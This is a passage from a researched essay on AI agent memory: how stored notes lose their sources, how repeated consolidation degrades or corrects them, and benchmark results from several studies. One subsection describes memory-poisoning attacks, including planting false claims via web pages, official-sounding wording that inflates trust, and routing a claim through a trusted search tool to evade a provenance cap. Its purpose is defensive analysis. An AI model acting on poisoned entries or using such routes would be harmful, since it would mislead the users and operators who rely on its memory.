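Models differ in how well they avoid unanchored entries. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude answered a series of questions about a database, learned the right answer after each, and could leave notes for later sessions. According to 机器之心, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of unchecked guesses, while Opus 4.7 began to mark which facts it had checked. Most of Opus 5's entries gave a rule and the reason for thinking it correct, which is a simple anchor.

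Summaries lose the source of a claim even when the original statement gave one. *Manufactured Confidence* points out that once an agent has compressed an early conclusion into its notes and lost the source, it can't derive the conclusion again or correct it. In its tests with the false note about Alice's clearance, agents responded to how confidently the note stated the claim, regardless of the source, so a source label doesn't help if the agent ignores it.

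Long sessions make the loss worse. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) joined sessions into longer ones and gave them to Mem0 and another memory system, MemU. As the sessions grew, both systems wrote fewer and less informative entries. The researchers checked the entries by hand and found that they left out more and more of the evidence needed to answer the test questions.

When rereading its memory, an agent can also mistake its own inference for an observation. E4 looks exactly like something the agent saw in the export's settings. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for errors in memory systems, gives a conversational example. The assistant tells a user that it remembers Linda and Mark supporting them. The user thanks it but names Linda and Joseph. The memory system then saves Mark as a supporter, storing the assistant's mistake as a fact about the user.

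The same can happen with text from outside. Suppose the agent reads a web page claiming that the user has approved automatic deployments, and the extraction step saves "User approves automatic deployments". In a later session, the agent would think the user had changed their mind and might retire E2.

### The Pokémon Center on the wrong side of Mt. Moon

In November 2026, Anthropic published a detailed case of a wrong note from an experiment in which Claude played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder of notes. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A one-way drop near the entrance returns the player to the earlier road. Claude's landmark was the nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their team.

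As 机器之心 recounts, Claude wrongly noted that the Center was on the east side. When it walked out of the Center, it therefore concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and recorded Mt. Moon as done in its notes. A few steps later it fell down the drop. The fall should have counted against the note, but the navigation tool didn't show the drop, and Claude decided that it had merely walked too far west.

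With the wrong note, Claude retreated three times. After the third, it wrote that it should stop instead of going round again, but it received an automatic reply to continue. It then went back to Pewter City, the town before the mountain, to heal and restock. The run ended before Claude reached Cerulean City.

Anthropic also ran a dreaming pass on the folder that contained the error. In this pass, Claude compared the notes with the transcript, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, Claude went straight back to Mt. Moon and reached Cerulean City.

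The transcript was essential because the notes agreed with each other. Claude had inferred "Mt. Moon is done" from "The Center is on the east side", so a pass that only looked for contradictions between notes would have found none. The transcript also contained Claude's false remarks about having crossed the mountain, so the pass had to give more weight to what the game showed than to what Claude had written about it.

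The case shows that an agent can explain away evidence against a note, and that a transcript can contain enough to correct it. It doesn't show how often either happens. Anthropic chose a folder it knew contained an error, and the comparison includes only one route with the wrong note and one with the corrected note. Claude's progress at this point in the game also varies a lot. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an essay about earlier public runs, reports that Claude needed 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon in one run and had been stuck there for 24 hours in the next. A fairer test would repeat both conditions many times and also run the pass on correct notes to see how often it introduces errors.

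### How often stores invent or distort entries

HaluMem measures errors at the moment a system writes an entry, so a wrong entry counts even if no later question depends on it. A language model generated long conversations for 20 invented users, along with a reference list of what a memory system should save from each session. Some conversations contain traps, in which the assistant mentions something false about the user and the user doesn't confirm it. GPT-4o graded the entries. The table shows results for the shorter version, with about 160,000 tokens per user:

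| System | Entries written | Accuracy of all entries | Accuracy of entries that match the reference list | Reference facts saved | Traps saved as facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 16,291 | 61% | 86% | 43% | 43% |
| Supermemory | 22,551 | 61% | 90% | 42% | 48% |
| MemOS | 71,793 | 60% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| Memobase | 17,081 | 32% | 92% | 15% | 19% |

Mem0 may have invented or distorted fewer than 39% of its entries, even though its accuracy was 61%. Its entries about facts on the reference list were mostly right. The published totals imply that its other 5,735 entries averaged only about 14% accuracy, but some of these may be true details that the list left out. Chen and colleagues planted the traps, so the share saved doesn't measure how often such errors would occur naturally. But it does show that these systems often failed to distinguish what the user said from what the assistant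 said about the user.

The longer version of the benchmark adds irrelevant chat until each user's history reaches a million tokens. On this version, Supermemory wrote 77,134 entries, and their accuracy fell to 30%. Mem0 wrote only 2,433. It saved only 12% of the traps, but it also saved only 3% of the facts on the reference list.

These figures describe products as they were in 2025, and later work doesn't show what share of the entries in an ordinary agent's store is false. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), which checks facts before they enter the store, tests its filter on collections in which the researchers made half of the facts false by changing numbers or names, negating statements or adding contradictory clauses. These collections are useful for comparing filters, but not for estimating that share.

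### Errors that agents copy from their own experience

A wrong entry does more damage if the agent imitates it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store records of past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. When a new task resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce a similar output, which they call experience-following. If the stored output was wrong, the agent repeats the error, and the record of the new task can mislead it again later. Across three agents with different tasks, adding records selectively and deleting poor ones raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points over simpler policies.

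Deleting the original error may not be enough, because the agent can derive it again from its own logs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. An agent acts on a wrong rule, its log records those actions, and a later pass over the log produces the same rule. In the staging example, the agent might skip Friday's tests because of E3. A later pass finds no Friday tests in the logs and writes "Tests can't run on Fridays". Even if a user has deleted E3 in the meantime, the new entry remains and appears to rest on weeks of observation.

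In response, Wang and colleagues built an agent that keeps its raw records and their outcomes but no rules. For each task it can derive temporary guidance from similar past attempts, and it discards that guidance afterwards. They compared it with a variant that saved the guidance for reuse, on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table adds their results for a standard agent without memory:

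| Model and test | No memory | Guidance saved | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Saving the guidance lowered success in all four cases. With the Llama model, it removed nearly all the benefit of having a memory.

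In a broader comparison across three models and three benchmarks, agents that retrieved only raw records succeeded on 53.5% of tasks on average, agents that retrieved only saved rules on 49.0%, and agents that retrieved both on 49.3%. Storing the evidence alongside a rule evidently doesn't make an agent check the rule against it. Still, the paper's title overstates the case, since agents without memory averaged only about 41%.

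The evidence for error reproduction is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that flawed rules tended to come from records made under earlier flawed rules. But they identified flawed rules by their association with later failures, so the finding doesn't prove that one rule caused the next. Discarding guidance doesn't fully prevent the problem either, because a wrong rule can still influence the raw records.

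Their analysis does suggest a practical anchor for experience. Each record keeps the identifiers of the rules that were in the context when the agent acted, even after those rules are deleted. If the agent's logs did the same, a later pass could show that E3 was in the context whenever the agent skipped Friday's tests, so the missing tests are not evidence for E3.

### Memory poisoning and the provenance cap

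In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false information or instructions into an agent's store so that the agent acts on them in later sessions. The attacker doesn't need access to the store if the agent reads web pages, emails or shared documents and saves what it finds. Singh, the developer of Nous, cites two earlier attacks that succeeded about 77% and at least 80% of the time. OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, now lists memory poisoning among the main risks for agents.

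For a defender, the danger is that the entry stays in the store after the agent leaves the page. The agent can see that a stranger wrote the page while it is in context, but once the claim is stored as a short sentence, the agent can no longer tell where it came from unless an anchor preserves that information.

Some systems judge a claim by how it is worded. Singh tested this with a false statement written in an official tone ("Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified"). The model that estimates reliability gave such statements an average score of 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. Anyone who can write the text can therefore raise its score by making it sound official.

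Singh's remedy, the provenance cap, sets a ceiling according to where a statement came from:

$$r = \min(r_{\text{source}},\ r_{\text{wording}}).$$

A statement's reliability can't exceed the level set for its source, however confident the wording, though cautious wording can lower it. If that level is 0.2 for web pages, the MongoDB claim gets 0.2, not 0.96.

Singh simulated an attack on a belief that rested on four trusted statements, with 400 trials for each case. The table shows how often the attack changed the belief:

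| How the store treats statements | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps everything, majority decides | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Judges by wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Provenance cap of 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even 50 repetitions fail because Nous's update formula counts a statement with low reliability as evidence against what it says. With two possible values, each false statement with a reliability of 0.2 favours the original value by 4 to 1. A statement at 0.5 has no effect, and above that, enough repetitions will outweigh the original value. If the four trusted statements each have a reliability of 0.9, it takes 44 false ones at 0.55 to outweigh them. Singh found that the defence held against any number of repetitions at reliabilities up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

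This margin depends on how many values the agent considers. With three possible databases, the formula divides $1-r$ between two alternatives, so the neutral point falls to one third. A ceiling of 0.4, which would be safe with two databases, is then too high.

The cap affects true statements in the same way. When Singh sent a correct update through a source with a ceiling of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 21% in scenarios with many conflicting statements and 88% in those with few. A web page that accurately reports a change in an outside service would increase Nous's confidence in the outdated information. Giving weak sources a small positive weight and counting repeated copies once would be better, but the store would then have to recognize copies.

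An attacker can also get around the cap by passing the claim through a source the agent trusts. If a trusted internal search tool has indexed the attacker's page, and the store applies the tool's ceiling to the search results, the attack succeeds every time. The defence works again only if the store keeps the original source's low ceiling through every step, a technique called taint tracking. Singh describes this as a requirement but didn't build a general version. The simulation also assumes someone has already assigned every source the right ceiling.

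Other defences limit what a poisoned entry can do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors enter long tasks, proposes that instructions quoted in stored text should never trigger actions, because quoting an instruction doesn't authorize it. *Manufactured Confidence* recommends that no decision depend on a single memory. It found that agents could tell true claims from false ones only when they had a second source. If an agent reads in an entry that deployments no longer need approval, it should ask Dana before acting on this, however well the entry is worded.

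Attackers can also forge anchors. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tests notes that send the agent back to a source instead of giving it the answer. The strongest models resisted a fabricated source in 90% to 100% of cases, but a model with 8 billion parameters did so in at most 27%. The software should therefore record where a text came from when the agent reads it, and not rely on a source named in the text.

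### What a usable anchor contains

"From the configuration file" doesn't anchor E1 well enough, because the file has changed since March. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls for recording the source's version, the time of observation, the degree of uncertainty and the conclusions that depend on the entry. *CivicBench* (2026), which tests agents on public data from the web, links each claim to the tool output it came from, including the file, the field and the agent's step. *Reclaim Evaluation* adds a note on how complete the source is. When a source contained only part of the relevant data, agents confidently added up what they had unless the note warned them.

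An inferred entry needs more detail than an observed one. A full anchor for E4, "The nightly export reads from db-2", might look like this:

| Part of the anchor | Value for E4 |
|---|---|
| How the agent got it | Inference, not an observation |
| Evidence | E1, plus the assumption that the export uses staging's database |
| Location | Transcript of 3 March, step 14 |
| Version of the source | The configuration file as it was on 3 March |
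| Coverage | The agent didn't open the export's own settings |
| Entries that depend on it | None |

With this anchor, an agent that replaces E1 can find E4 and see that it has lost its support. The agent can also see from the line on coverage where to look next.

E3 can't have this kind of anchor, because nobody has evidence about the cause. But the agent can record that E3 is a guess, list the dates of the failures that prompted it, and suggest a test.

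### The cost of keeping transcripts

Many anchors point to a transcript, so they break when software such as Claude Code deletes old transcripts. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' evidence, says that agents work better with a compact memory, but that holding them accountable requires a record of where each entry came from, when it was valid and what it influenced.

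Conversation transcripts take up little space. One user's history in the longer version of HaluMem is a million tokens of English, or roughly four megabytes of plain text. Logs and screenshots from an agent's tools can take up far more. Rereading the transcripts requires more resources than storing them, because checking every entry against the full history means running millions of tokens through a model.

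The privacy risk of keeping transcripts is harder to reduce. A transcript contains everything from the session, including passwords in tool output, remarks about colleagues and details that the agent rightly chose not to save. If a user deletes an entry about their health but the transcript remains, a later dreaming pass could find the same information and write the entry again. Deleting the transcript as well protects the user, but it removes the anchors of every other entry from that session.

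One compromise is to keep only the passages that entries cite. Before deleting the session in which the user set the approval rule, the software could remove anything confidential from the user's sentence and copy it, with its date, into E2's anchor. The agent could then quote the rule to a colleague who disputes it. But it would have lost the rest of the conversation, where the user may have said that the rule covered only one release.

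## Repeated rewriting: when notes help an agent and when they harm it

Consolidation means rewriting transcripts or entries into fewer or more general entries, and AI companies call it dreaming when it runs between sessions. A dreaming pass corrected Claude's wrong note about Mt. Moon, but such a pass also rewrites notes that were already right. In May 2026 researchers, mostly from universities, reported that repeated consolidation can leave an agent worse off than if it had no notes. Six months later Anthropic reported large gains from notes and from dreaming.

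### A dreaming pass, step by step

In 2025, researchers at the software company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed sleep-time compute, in which a model uses the idle time between interactions to organize information before anyone asks for it. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, distinguishes this kind of consolidation, which tries to improve an existing store, from extraction, which turns new experience into entries. Both happen before anyone knows what the next task will be.

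In May 2026, Anthropic launched dreaming, a scheduled process that reads past sessions and memory stores. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasts it with compaction, which summarizes one conversation with one agent. Dreaming can combine sessions from several agents, so it can detect a mistake that each agent made only once.

Suppose a pass runs on the staging store on 5 June, three days after the agent read db-5 in the configuration file:

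1. The software gives the model the current store and the transcripts written since the last pass.
2. The model searches the transcripts for things that later sessions may need, such as a recurring mistake or a preference that several users share.
3. It merges entries on the same subject. If two sessions in June each saved a note about db-5, one note remains.
4. It compares the entries with the transcripts. The reading of 2 June contradicts E1, so E1 becomes history. E4, the entry about the nightly export, loses its support, and E3 turns out to be a guess.
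5. The software saves the result, either over the old store or as a new version beside it.

Anthropic's customers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first. Other systems may skip some of these steps. Without step 4, a pass can only rearrange what the notes already contain. If the software overwrites the old store, nobody can undo a bad merge.

Repetition matters because each pass starts from the output of the last one. Let $p_n$ be the probability that a certain detail is still in the store after $n$ passes. If a pass keeps a detail that is present with probability $s$, and restores a missing one from the transcripts with probability $r$, then

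$$p_{n+1} = s\,p_n + r\,(1-p_n).$$

Without transcripts, $r=0$ and an original detail survives $n$ passes with probability $s^n$. Even at $s=0.98$, only 36% of the original details remain after 50 passes. If each pass also restores a missing detail with probability $r=0.1$, the share levels off at $r/(1-s+r)$, or 83%. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the false statements that a rewrite can add.

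### Nineteen puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether notes degrade even when the experience behind them is good. They generated puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Each puzzle combines one of six ways of selecting objects with one of seven things to do to them, such as recolouring the objects inside a frame. The model answers by writing a short Python function.

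GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without notes. The researchers then had it work through the same 19 again and update a store of lessons after each one, with the correct solutions available every time. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 with its notes in context, or 52.6%. (The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of 54%, but the body puts the failures at just under half.)

A second version of the agent consolidated all 19 puzzles in a single update. It still solved every puzzle after both 10 and 50 rounds, so neither bad evidence nor the number of rounds alone can explain the drop. The failing agent differed in that it saw one puzzle at a time and fitted each into lessons it had drawn from the others. Prompt length wasn't the cause either, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

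One objection is that the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved. A model's output varies between runs, so some of those successes may have been lucky, and a second attempt without notes might also have scored below 100%. The perfect score after consolidation in one update makes this unlikely as the main explanation. Zhang and colleagues also ran the test ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles that the model could solve without notes:

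| Notes | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The first round hardly changed the average, but the agent now failed a third of the puzzles every time. The published figures imply that it solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. Early notes therefore made the agent succeed more consistently on some puzzles and fail more consistently on others. By the tenth round, even the puzzles it could still solve were solved only about 64% of the time.

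### What the update is allowed to do

To find out which part of the update does the damage, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through the same puzzles in the same order, one per update, and changed only what the update could see or do. After 400 steps the results were:

| What the update may do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite entries in place | 43.2% |
| Add entries only, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
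| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add entries only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Nothing: the agent keeps the raw transcripts | 76.6% |

The table doesn't clearly support the paper's claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step. Banning rewriting by itself gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old entries as well gained another 20. This suggests that much of the harm came from reading earlier lessons while writing new ones. A model that sees a slightly wrong lesson may interpret the next puzzle to fit it. Allowing deletion gained 14 points, presumably because the agent could throw out bad lessons.

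Summarizing itself accounts for the remaining 6.6 points between the best consolidating version and the raw transcripts, which is a small part of the total loss. This is a reason for a dreaming process to write each new entry from the transcripts and not look at the old entries until the new one is finished, although it then needs a separate step to find duplicates and contradictions.

*Agentic Context Engineering*, an earlier paper that introduced the memory system ACE in 2025, reported a more abrupt failure. A model that rewrites its whole store at once can replace a long, detailed text with a short and much less useful one. The paper called this context collapse, a term that RaMem later used for the loss of the conditions under which an entry applies. ACE makes small, itemized changes instead. When Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on ALFWorld's household tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, the agent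 completed 79% of them, compared with 54% without memory. ACE had condensed its notes from records of past attempts, and the agent completed 90% of the tasks when given those records themselves.

### Frontier models in charge of their own notes

A fixed update rule might handicap a capable model. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave four models a general coding agent, OpenCode, and full freedom to inspect, revise and delete their notes. Accuracy on the puzzles was:

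| Model | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. The paper states that every model fell to its no-memory level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above that level. GLM 5.2 ended where it began, and the other two ended ten points lower.

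Some decline from the highest score would be expected even if the notes did no harm, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually a lucky one. All the scores are multiples of two points, which fits a test of 50 puzzles, so GPT-5.5's initial gain may be a single puzzle. The 22-point falls are too large to explain this way. Comparing the final score with the no-memory score avoids the problem, and by that measure memory helped one model, made no difference to another and hurt two.

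Scores rose and then fell on other tasks too. In ScienceWorld, the game about school science experiments, they peaked after about 20 updates and fell until the test ended at 100. In WebShop, a simulated shop, an agent using a method called Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 with notes from 8 examples and 0.20 with notes from 128, the same as the agent without memory.

The study also reports that each of seven published memory systems declined from its peak in at least one setting. This is weak evidence, because almost any fluctuating score would show such a decline.

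### Wrong groups, lost conditions and narrow lessons

Zhang and colleagues trace the bad notes to three causes. A model may group experiences that don't belong together, drop the conditions under which a lesson holds, or see so many similar cases that the lesson fits only those.

An agent groups examples poorly when it has to write a lesson too early. In the puzzle experiments, a model that had to consolidate after every eight examples often merged puzzles of different types. A model that could keep raw examples eventually sorted them well, but its collection took 71 steps, or 568 examples, to cover all six types. In ALFWorld, notes also degraded faster when each update mixed several kinds of task.

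Repeated rewriting could strip the conditions from a note in the staging store. An agent might begin with "Don't load test data into staging while the Friday backup runs". A later pass shortens this to "Don't load test data while a backup runs", and the next one to "Avoid loading data into staging". Each version is a plausible summary of the one before, but the last would stop the agent from doing part of its job. In ALFWorld, lessons from one kind of task similarly misled the agent on another. Some tasks require it to move an object, and others require it to clean the object first.

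A test with 15 successive ScienceWorld tasks shows how this builds up. One agent wrote fresh notes for each task, and another consolidated all the tasks so far into a single store. The second agent finished 203 points behind the first. As rated by a judge model, its store accumulated overgeneralized entries at about five times the rate of the fresh notes, and useless entries at about twenty times the rate.

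Overfitting is the opposite error. When the researchers repeatedly gave the agent puzzles of one type, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. One note printed in the paper shows how this can happen. Its instructions are to recolour every object in the left grid and copy the right grid unchanged. That works for the puzzle the note came from, but the generator also makes puzzles in which the solver must flip or outline the objects on the left.

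A single bad entry can lower an agent's success rate. In WebShop, deleting one stored workflow raised the success rate because it had led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have bought the product. On the puzzles, automatic prompt optimization recovered part of the loss, but it did so by instructing the solver to distrust its notes.

### Keeping the records instead

An agent can also put its records of past attempts into the context without drawing general lessons from them. Zhang and colleagues compared this with four ways of distilling lessons, across ten combinations of model and benchmark. Giving the agent every record beat the best lesson method in seven of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 92% with every record and 83% with the best lesson method in ALFWorld, but 66% and 74% in AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in everyday apps. At least in WebShop, each record was itself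 a shortened account of a single attempt.

In the puzzle experiments, the researchers also let the agent choose at each step whether to keep a raw example, delete something or consolidate. It kept raw examples by default and wrote few lessons, and it was about twice as accurate as an agent that had to consolidate every time. An agent that couldn't consolidate at all did as well as the one that could choose. When the raw examples were removed from the choosing agent's context, its accuracy fell back to the level of an agent with no memory. This is consistent with the work by Wang and colleagues on error reproduction, in which saved rules did worse than temporary ones.

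A store that keeps everything grows without end, and it becomes harmful when the world changes, as in the TEPA test, where a store of all past experience did worse than no store. But the rules of the puzzles never change, so old examples don't become stale. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need abstraction, and they recommend that the agent choose when to consolidate and keep the records.

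### Anthropic's results with notes

Notes look much more helpful in the experiments that Anthropic published in November 2026, although the notes in the database-question task came from ordinary sessions rather than from dreaming. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* reports that memory raised the average reward on this task from 0.655 to 0.838 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest baseline and gained the most, rising from 0.564 to about 0.82.

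机器之心 describes the task as a loop in which a good note-taker, after a wrong answer, records the failure, proposes an explanation, tests it against the database and saves the result as a rule. Sonnet 4.6 stopped at the explanation. Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections for the wrong ones. Opus 5 was the first to complete the loop. Its notes also held the answers to earlier questions and warnings about pitfalls, so they were partly a record of individual cases, the kind of material that helped agents in the puzzle experiments.

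Some of the difference between models came from whether they read their notes. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes less than half the time before answering, while Sonnet 5 read them nine times in ten without a reminder. When Sonnet 4.6 was instructed to read its notes first and to test its explanations, its score nearly doubled.

More specific instructions could do harm. When told to record only failures, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of memory. A list of failures rules out some approaches but doesn't preserve the ones that worked. Saving only successes also failed in the TEPA test, where the store kept recommending a tool that had stopped working, so an agent apparently needs to record both.

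### Many files and few badges

In Pokémon Red, players earn badges by beating gym leaders. 机器之心 compares the notes of two Claude models playing the game after about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7 had one badge and had written 413 files in 225 folders, with a file for each battle, item and character. Fable 5 had four badges and had nine files in two folders, plus a summary called `global.md`.

The older model's notes kept going out of date because the game changed at every step. The model also spent more and more of its time on the notes. Around step 10,000 it began a fourth "main" memory folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and didn't move in the game.

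Fable 5 left out of its notes what the screen already showed, such as the player's money and position, and saved plans, routes and tested rules. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then wrote a note to change the timing after three failures. One success is weak evidence for such a rule in a game with random outcomes, but the note also records what happened.

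The comparison can't show how much of Fable 5's lead came from its notes, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would probably have played better with any notes, or with none. A fairer test would give each model the other's folder. The 17 wasted steps are better evidence, because the agent spent them maintaining its notes instead of playing.

### A wiki written while dreaming

Anthropic's largest dreaming experiment used the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had bought, which came to about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 wrote a wiki about them. They added linked pages, merged duplicates and compared claims with the original files. Claude then answered 25 questions, and graders measured how many of the criteria for a good answer it met. 机器之心 gives these scores:

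| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and the finished wiki | 61% |

The wiki improved with more dreaming, the reverse of what happened to the puzzle notes. But even after 128 sessions, it did worse by itself than a search of the originals. Using the wiki together with the originals beat search alone by eight points, but that is a difference of two questions out of 25, so the lead may not hold on a larger set.

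Each answer also took about 20,000 fewer tokens with the wiki. If the dreaming sessions read the whole collection once, it would take about 21,000 questions to save as many tokens as that reading used. They may have read much less, but the savings grow with each question, so a wiki suits a collection that people consult often.

Whether a wiki helps depends on the questions. On 24 questions about company mergers, most of which required information from several files, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. In a legal task where a single document usually held the answer, the wiki did not clearly help. In another case, Claude turned 10 documents totaling 115 KB into a 68-page wiki of 203 KB, which gave the agent more to read.

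One of these experiments reproduced a problem from the puzzle study. Several agents summarized contract terms in a shared wiki table, overwrote each other's work and left terms out. A legal brief written from the wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts, or 72%. Anthropic then had Claude study the failures and revise the instructions for building the wiki. Under the new instructions, one agent wrote each contract's page and quoted the terms word for word, and the score rose. But Claude had learned from failures on the same task, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other contracts.

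### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments used different models, tasks and scoring, so their numbers can't be compared directly. But several explanations for the disagreement can be checked against the details of the experiments.

Whether the transcripts survive explains a good deal about when notes help or harm an agent, provided that the agent can read the transcripts when it acts. GPT-5.4 wrote misleading lessons even though it had the correct solutions during every update, and the solver then had only those lessons. In Anthropic's wiki experiment, Claude did best when it could search the originals as well as the notes. In both studies, condensed notes without the sources did worse than the sources.

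Kumar goes further and reports that dreaming adds nothing on strong models if the agent can search its own event log. That conflicts with the eight-point gain from adding a wiki to search. The results may differ partly because one agent's session log is probably easier to search than 350,000 company files.

Agents clearly did worse in the puzzle experiments when they were forced to consolidate their notes. But the scores of the four frontier models in OpenCode also fell, even though those models could leave their notes alone. Being able to choose helped the agent that also had a separate place for raw examples, but it may do little good if an agent has already discarded them.

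Whether a rewrite covers new or old material also matters. The wiki experiment had 128 sessions and 420 million tokens of documents, so most sessions probably found files that had not yet been summarized. In the test with 19 puzzles, every round after the first went over old material. "More consolidation" therefore meant wider coverage in the wiki experiment but repeated processing in the puzzle test.

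Anthropic's own results show that newer models keep better notes. Claude Sonnet 5 is the only model covered in both sets of experiments, and the only one of the four tested in OpenCode to finish above its no-memory score. This fits the idea that rewriting does less harm when the model takes better notes, but it is a single case. Opus 5, the first model to complete the loop of testing and recording rules, isn't among those four. Using a smaller model to save money can also make the notes worse. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote a good store and the much smaller GPT-5 nano kept updating it, and the notes became less useful to all three models that read them.

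GPT-5.4 already solved all 19 puzzles, so notes could lower its score but not raise it. The puzzles also come in six types that look alike, which makes it easy to apply a lesson to the wrong type. In the database task, the agent can learn facts about one database that it couldn't have known beforehand, and those facts stay useful from one question to the next. An assistant that works on one project for months is more like the database agent, while one that serves many teams with similar but separate systems could easily apply a lesson from one team's system to another's.

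Each group's aims affected which tasks it chose to test. Anthropic sells dreaming as a service. At launch, it said that agents at one customer, the legal software firm Harvey, had completion rates about six times as high with dreaming. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so the earlier rate was at most about 17%, and the multiple reflects the low starting point as much as the improvement. Kumar's post appears on the blog of Hatchery, a company with its own design for agent memory. Zhang and colleagues built their puzzle stream partly to make consolidation failures more visible. These aims don't make the figures wrong, and Anthropic published several failures of its own.

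Zhang and colleagues report accuracy at the end of a long run, while Anthropic's database figures are averages over the whole series of questions, which can hide a late decline. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on each of the first 80 questions and 0.6 on each of the last 20. Its average is 0.84, about what Opus 5.5 achieved, but its score on the last 20 questions is below what Opus 5.5 scored without memory. A running average would show this decline only as a drop from 0.9 to 0.84.

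Consolidation probably helps an agent when it adds an index or a tested rule to evidence the agent can still consult, and harms it when the agent has only the rewritten text. The experiments support the claim about harm better than the claim about help. None of the comparisons with large gains separates the effect of rewriting notes from the effect of having notes at all.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

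A fair test would give one model the same tasks in the same order and vary only what it carries between tasks. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, recommends comparing the agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks, which shows whether memory helps at all. To measure what rewriting contributes, the test also needs an agent with searchable transcripts, one with notes written once from those transcripts, one that rewrites its notes after every task, and one with both rewritten notes and transcripts.

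These agents should have the same limits on how much they can read before answering and on total computation, including computation between sessions. Otherwise a dreaming agent may do better just because it used more computation. An agent without a store could use the same computation for a second attempt at the task.

The search method must also stay the same, or a failure to find the notes may be mistaken for a flaw in them. Lorica describes an agent that had saved a rule for every recurring puzzle, but its software loaded only six entries before showing it the task. The right rule reached the agent on 40 of the 154 occasions when it could have helped (26%), so rewriting the rules would have achieved little. Zhang and colleagues generally gave the solver every entry, so failed searches don't explain their results, but large stores don't work this way.

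Researchers should score the agent at checkpoints chosen in advance. At each one, the agent should repeat tasks it has already solved, to reveal forgetting, and attempt variations on them, to reveal overfitting. It should also face tasks whose facts have changed since it wrote its notes, which would show whether an agent that keeps all its transcripts starts to follow outdated ones. The researchers should also choose the tasks using separate runs, so that lucky successes don't inflate the baseline.

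Finally, the test needs many independently built stores. One bad lesson in the third session can affect every later task, so 400 steps with a single store are closer to one observation than to 400. The ten runs on 33 puzzles showed that after one round the agent could no longer solve 11 of them. The average alone would have hidden this loss, because it had barely moved.

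## What a person learns by reading the store

The lessons that lowered GPT-5.4's score on puzzles it could already solve were in plain English, and anyone could have opened the file and read them. A common argument for keeping an agent's memory in ordinary language is that people can check it this way. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What the agent has learned is in the store.
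2. People can read the store and understand it.
3. The agent acts on the entries as written.
4. Therefore, reading the store shows what the agent will do, and editing the store changes what it will do.

The argument works well for E1. A user who opens the store on 2 June can see "Staging uses database db-2", remember that staging has moved, and change the name before the agent loads any data. It works less well when the store is large, when an entry is vague, or when other entries depend on the one the user edits.

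### Knowledge outside the store

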